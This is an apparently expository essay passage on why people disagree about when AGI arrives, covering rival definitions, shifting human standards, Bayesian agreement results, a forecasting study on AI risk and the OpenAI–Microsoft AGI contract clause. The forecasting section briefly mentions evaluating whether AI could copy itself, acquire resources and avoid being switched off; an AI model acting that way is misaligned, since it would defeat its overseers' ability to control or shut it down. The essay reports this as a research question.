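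AGI has several of these marks, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. "Intelligence" is a term of praise that covers many abilities, and people revise it as new cases appear. Rival groups know that others dispute the term and use the dispute to their advantage. The paper leaves open whether these groups share an accepted example. The human mind could be one, since nearly everyone agrees that people have general intelligence, but the groups could still disagree about whether a machine has to match one person or the best specialist in every field.

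The paper also shows why more results may not settle the disagreement. Google DeepMind classifies systems by how well and how broadly they perform. A group of 33 researchers compares a system's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills. Because these definitions measure different things, a perfect result on one needn't change whether a system meets another.

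The paper's trial case was the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, a profile of mental abilities, or learning. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Newer systems might change some of these verdicts, and the paper's single author chose the definitions and scored them himself, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure its size.

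Offering each side its own label, say AGI-1 and AGI-2, helps distinguish this sort of contest from Maya and Tom's misunderstanding. Maya and Tom would accept the labels and stop arguing. If a company and its critics both insist on plain "AGI", they are competing for a title that brings attention, investment and perhaps regulation, and evidence can't show who should have it.

"No worse than a tool-assisted human at any cognitive task" is a less coveted label, and it is easier to discuss one task at a time. Some disagreement would remain wherever quality is a matter of taste. Two editors can read the same hundred essays, agree about all the facts and punctuation, and still disagree about whether the AI's essays are as good as those by tool-assisted humans.

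### Standards that shift

A person's standard can also change without her noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some of the 21 participants in the first study, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, those participants were calling dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. Participants who saw a constant share of blue dots didn't change their judgments in this way.

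Levari and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. They warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told some to be consistent, and paid some for consistency. They also reduced the number of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually. The effect persisted every time. It appeared again when other participants judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and when participants acting as an ethics board decided whether to allow 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

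Something similar could happen to people who check AI's work. Suppose an editor reads 100 machine-written reports a month, and the number with serious errors falls from 50 to 6 over several years. If she responds like Levari's participants, she will start rejecting reports for faults she used to let pass, and her records will show less progress than the machine has made. Levari and colleagues also found the reverse effect. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue. As machines produce impressive work more often, people may likewise become slower to call it impressive. Both effects would make AI seem to reach human level later than it did.

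None of these experiments involved AI, and an hour of judging coloured dots may be a poor guide to years of professional work. The effect also depends on whether people learn if their answers were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People widened their idea of blue without feedback, as in the earlier experiments, but narrowed it with feedback and began to reject dots they had earlier called blue.

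So feedback itself shifted the standard. An editor who heard after every report whether she had judged it correctly might start to miss the few serious errors that were left, and conclude too early that the machine no longer needed her. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who first worked with feedback didn't widen the category when they later worked without it. A publisher could check for a shift in either direction by slipping old reports into each new batch. If the editor now rejects a report that she passed in 2024, her standard has changed. Evidence can therefore correct for this cause of disagreement if somebody kept the old reports.

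In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin asked people how far AI shares each of 20 human traits. People saw ten of the traits, including humour, morality and love, as distinctively human, and the other ten, including logic, language and memory, as shared with AI. In further experiments, about 800 people, most of them American, rated how essential each trait is to being human. Some had first read an article about advances in AI, while others had read about trees or read nothing. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than the other participants did.

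This is only indirect evidence about AGI's arrival. Someone can think love is essential to being human and still accept that a machine drafts contracts as well as any lawyer. The evidence matters if people add traits like love to their definition of AGI after machines have met the old one.

### When raising the bar is reasonable

It is reasonable to drop a test for AGI that turns out to measure less than people thought, though people who believe AGI is already here often call this moving the goalposts. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't play draughts or summarise a newspaper article, so chess proved a poor test of other abilities. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute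 Turing tests was a similar reason to want a harder version, since the model did best when it pretended to be someone who didn't know much.

To show that she isn't just protecting her conclusion, a sceptic can write down in advance what else she would expect of a machine that passed a given test. Suppose she expects a machine that wins a mathematics olympiad to be able to do a company's accounts as well. If the winner can't, she is right to stop relying on the olympiad. If it can and she then asks for poetry, she has changed her criteria after seeing the result.

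The definition of matching tool-assisted humans has always let people use the tools available at the time, so a critic who compares the AI of 2035 with a lawyer using the tools of 2035 hasn't changed the standard.

### Agreement between ideal reasoners

If people agree on a definition and keep to it, one might expect them to reach the same forecast, provided they are reasonable and talk for long enough. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result of this kind in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He assumed that two people would give an event the same probability if they had the same information, and that both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. He also assumed that their current probabilities are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Under those conditions their probabilities must be equal, even if neither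 has told the other her evidence.

Suppose two forecasters both start by giving such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2035. Each then privately sees the result of a separate trial that has an 80% chance of pointing the right way. One result favours arrival before 2035 and the other counts against it, so the first forecaster announces 80% and the second announces 20%. Each can work out from the other's number what the other saw. Because the two results cancel out, both forecasters return to 50%.

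If both trials had been favourable, each forecaster would have announced 80% and then, on hearing the other, moved up to about 94%, because the combined odds would be 4 × 4, or 16 to 1. Each forecaster treats the other's opinion as evidence instead of just averaging the two forecasts.

Real forecasters seldom satisfy these conditions. They start from different probabilities, and they don't know exactly how the others reason. Enough shared evidence can overcome different starting points, but only if people know how to interpret it. Suppose everyone knows that monthly test results are favourable 70% of the time if arrival is near and 40% of the time if it is far away. If 70 of the first 100 results are favourable, the evidence supports "near" by nearly 100 million to one. A sceptic who initially gave "near" a 10% probability would then be almost certain that arrival is near.

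*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, showed that people who are unsure how to interpret results may still disagree after seeing unlimited data. If 70% of results are favourable, everyone will know that after seeing enough of them. But they can't learn from the results how likely that percentage would be if arrival were near, or if it were far away.

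A forecaster can estimate how likely the observed percentage would be if arrival were near, and how likely it would be if arrival were far away. *R* is the first likelihood divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, her odds on "near" after unlimited data are her starting odds multiplied by *R*.

Suppose an enthusiast thinks a score of 70% is four times as likely if arrival is near as if it isn't, so *R* = 4. A sceptic thinks companies train their models for the tests, and that the models would score 70% either way, so *R* = 1. Both begin by giving near arrival a 50% chance. The enthusiast ends at 80% and the sceptic stays at 50%. Another thousand results won't move either of them, because both already know the percentage. Different starting points also cause lasting disagreement. Someone who began at 10% and agreed with the enthusiast about *R* would end at only 31%.

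The result holds only if each forecaster thinks that no long-run percentage would rule out either a near or a distant arrival. Even a slight doubt about what the test results mean can leave a large disagreement if the forecasters think that tests could occasionally be very misleading. If they think that such misleading tests are extremely rare, the disagreement shrinks as the doubt does.

Most disagreements about forecasts end when the event happens or the deadline passes. Forecasters who disagree about whether someone will land on Mars by 2040 will know the answer in 2041. With AI, they may get only more test scores, whose meaning they already dispute. A trial that measured how much people add to an AI's work would narrow the disagreement more than many more benchmark results would, because it would measure what they disagree about.

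### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion changes people's minds in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023. The "concerned" participants were experts who thought AI might well cause a catastrophe, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

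At the end, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would judge AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

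Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen then, which nobody has experienced, rather than about when AI would match people. The study also had only 22 participants, and the researchers had picked people who disagreed strongly. Disagreement about dates may be easier to reduce, since forecasters can check their expectations against new models every few months. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, still differed in November 2026 about whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, but they were far closer than the groups in this study.

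### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Financial interests can prolong a disagreement about a date. For nearly seven years, a contract gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests in when AGI arrived. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's rights would therefore end when AGI arrived, a point that nobody could identify.

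In its announcement, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. Its contract with Microsoft instead defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A machine that did most paid work better than the people now doing it, without being a world expert in anything, would have been AGI under the contract but not by the description OpenAI gave the public.

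OpenAI and Microsoft also needed someone to decide when AGI had been reached. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that, according to OpenAI's website, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide, and Microsoft's licences excluded AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. He thought there could be a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its nonprofit mission, because that mission might conflict with Microsoft's interest in profit.

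The reported $100 billion profit test also dates from that year, and applying it would still have required judgment. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report from the news site The Information that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems were *able* to generate that sum, the most that its earliest investors could receive. Someone would therefore have had to estimate whether a system could earn that much before it had done so.

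Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The announcement didn't define AGI or say who would sit on the panel, and the companies changed the terms again six months later.

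| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host access to OpenAI's models for developers | Until AGI | Ended |
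| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |

Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict, which would have ended its payments and let it sell through other companies' data centres, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI softened the conflict, because Microsoft also gained when OpenAI became more valuable. The panel kept OpenAI from deciding alone, but OpenAI had some control over the timing because the panel would begin its work only after OpenAI declared AGI.

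The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before signing a deal that depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, so that target is not yet defined either.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison and The Decoder both took it to mean the end of the contract's AGI clause. They seem to be right, because none of the terms listed in the announcement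 depends on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

When Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era that September, Microsoft had much less reason to care whether he was right, because the companies had stopped making payments depend on AGI. A formal declaration of AGI a year earlier could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, and its lawyers would have had good reason to fight over the definition. The companies changed the payment terms without learning anything that settled what AGI was.

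### What a rule can settle

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced a disputed event with calendar dates. People who want a contract or a bet to depend on AI's progress can instead write a rule for deciding when the event has happened, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for their bet, Metaculus did for its questions, and economists have done for recessions. Such a rule works if the people it affects accept it before they know the result.

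For example, a software company and a translation agency might agree that the agency's fee will fall once its translators no longer improve the software's work. They could specify a trial with 1,000 documents translated by the software alone and 1,000 by translators using it. Clients would judge the translations without knowing which were which. The fee would fall the day after a trial ruled out the possibility that the software alone scored more than five percentage points lower than the translators using it. Neither side could then object that the software hadn't really caught up.

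The two companies would have to agree beforehand on matters such as who chooses the documents, how skilled the translators are, and what happens if nobody pays for the trial. They would also have to keep the documents secret, or the software company could train its system on them. A rule that suited their contract might not suit anyone else. A government that wanted to help translators find other work, for example, would need to act before their contribution reached zero, since clients might stop hiring them earlier.

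People outside the contract could ignore its date. In 2036 a linguist might show that in March 2034 translators were still catching mistakes in legal documents from a few small languages the trial had left out. She would be right that the software had not matched them at every task by then, but the agency would still have to accept the lower fee from 15 March 2034.
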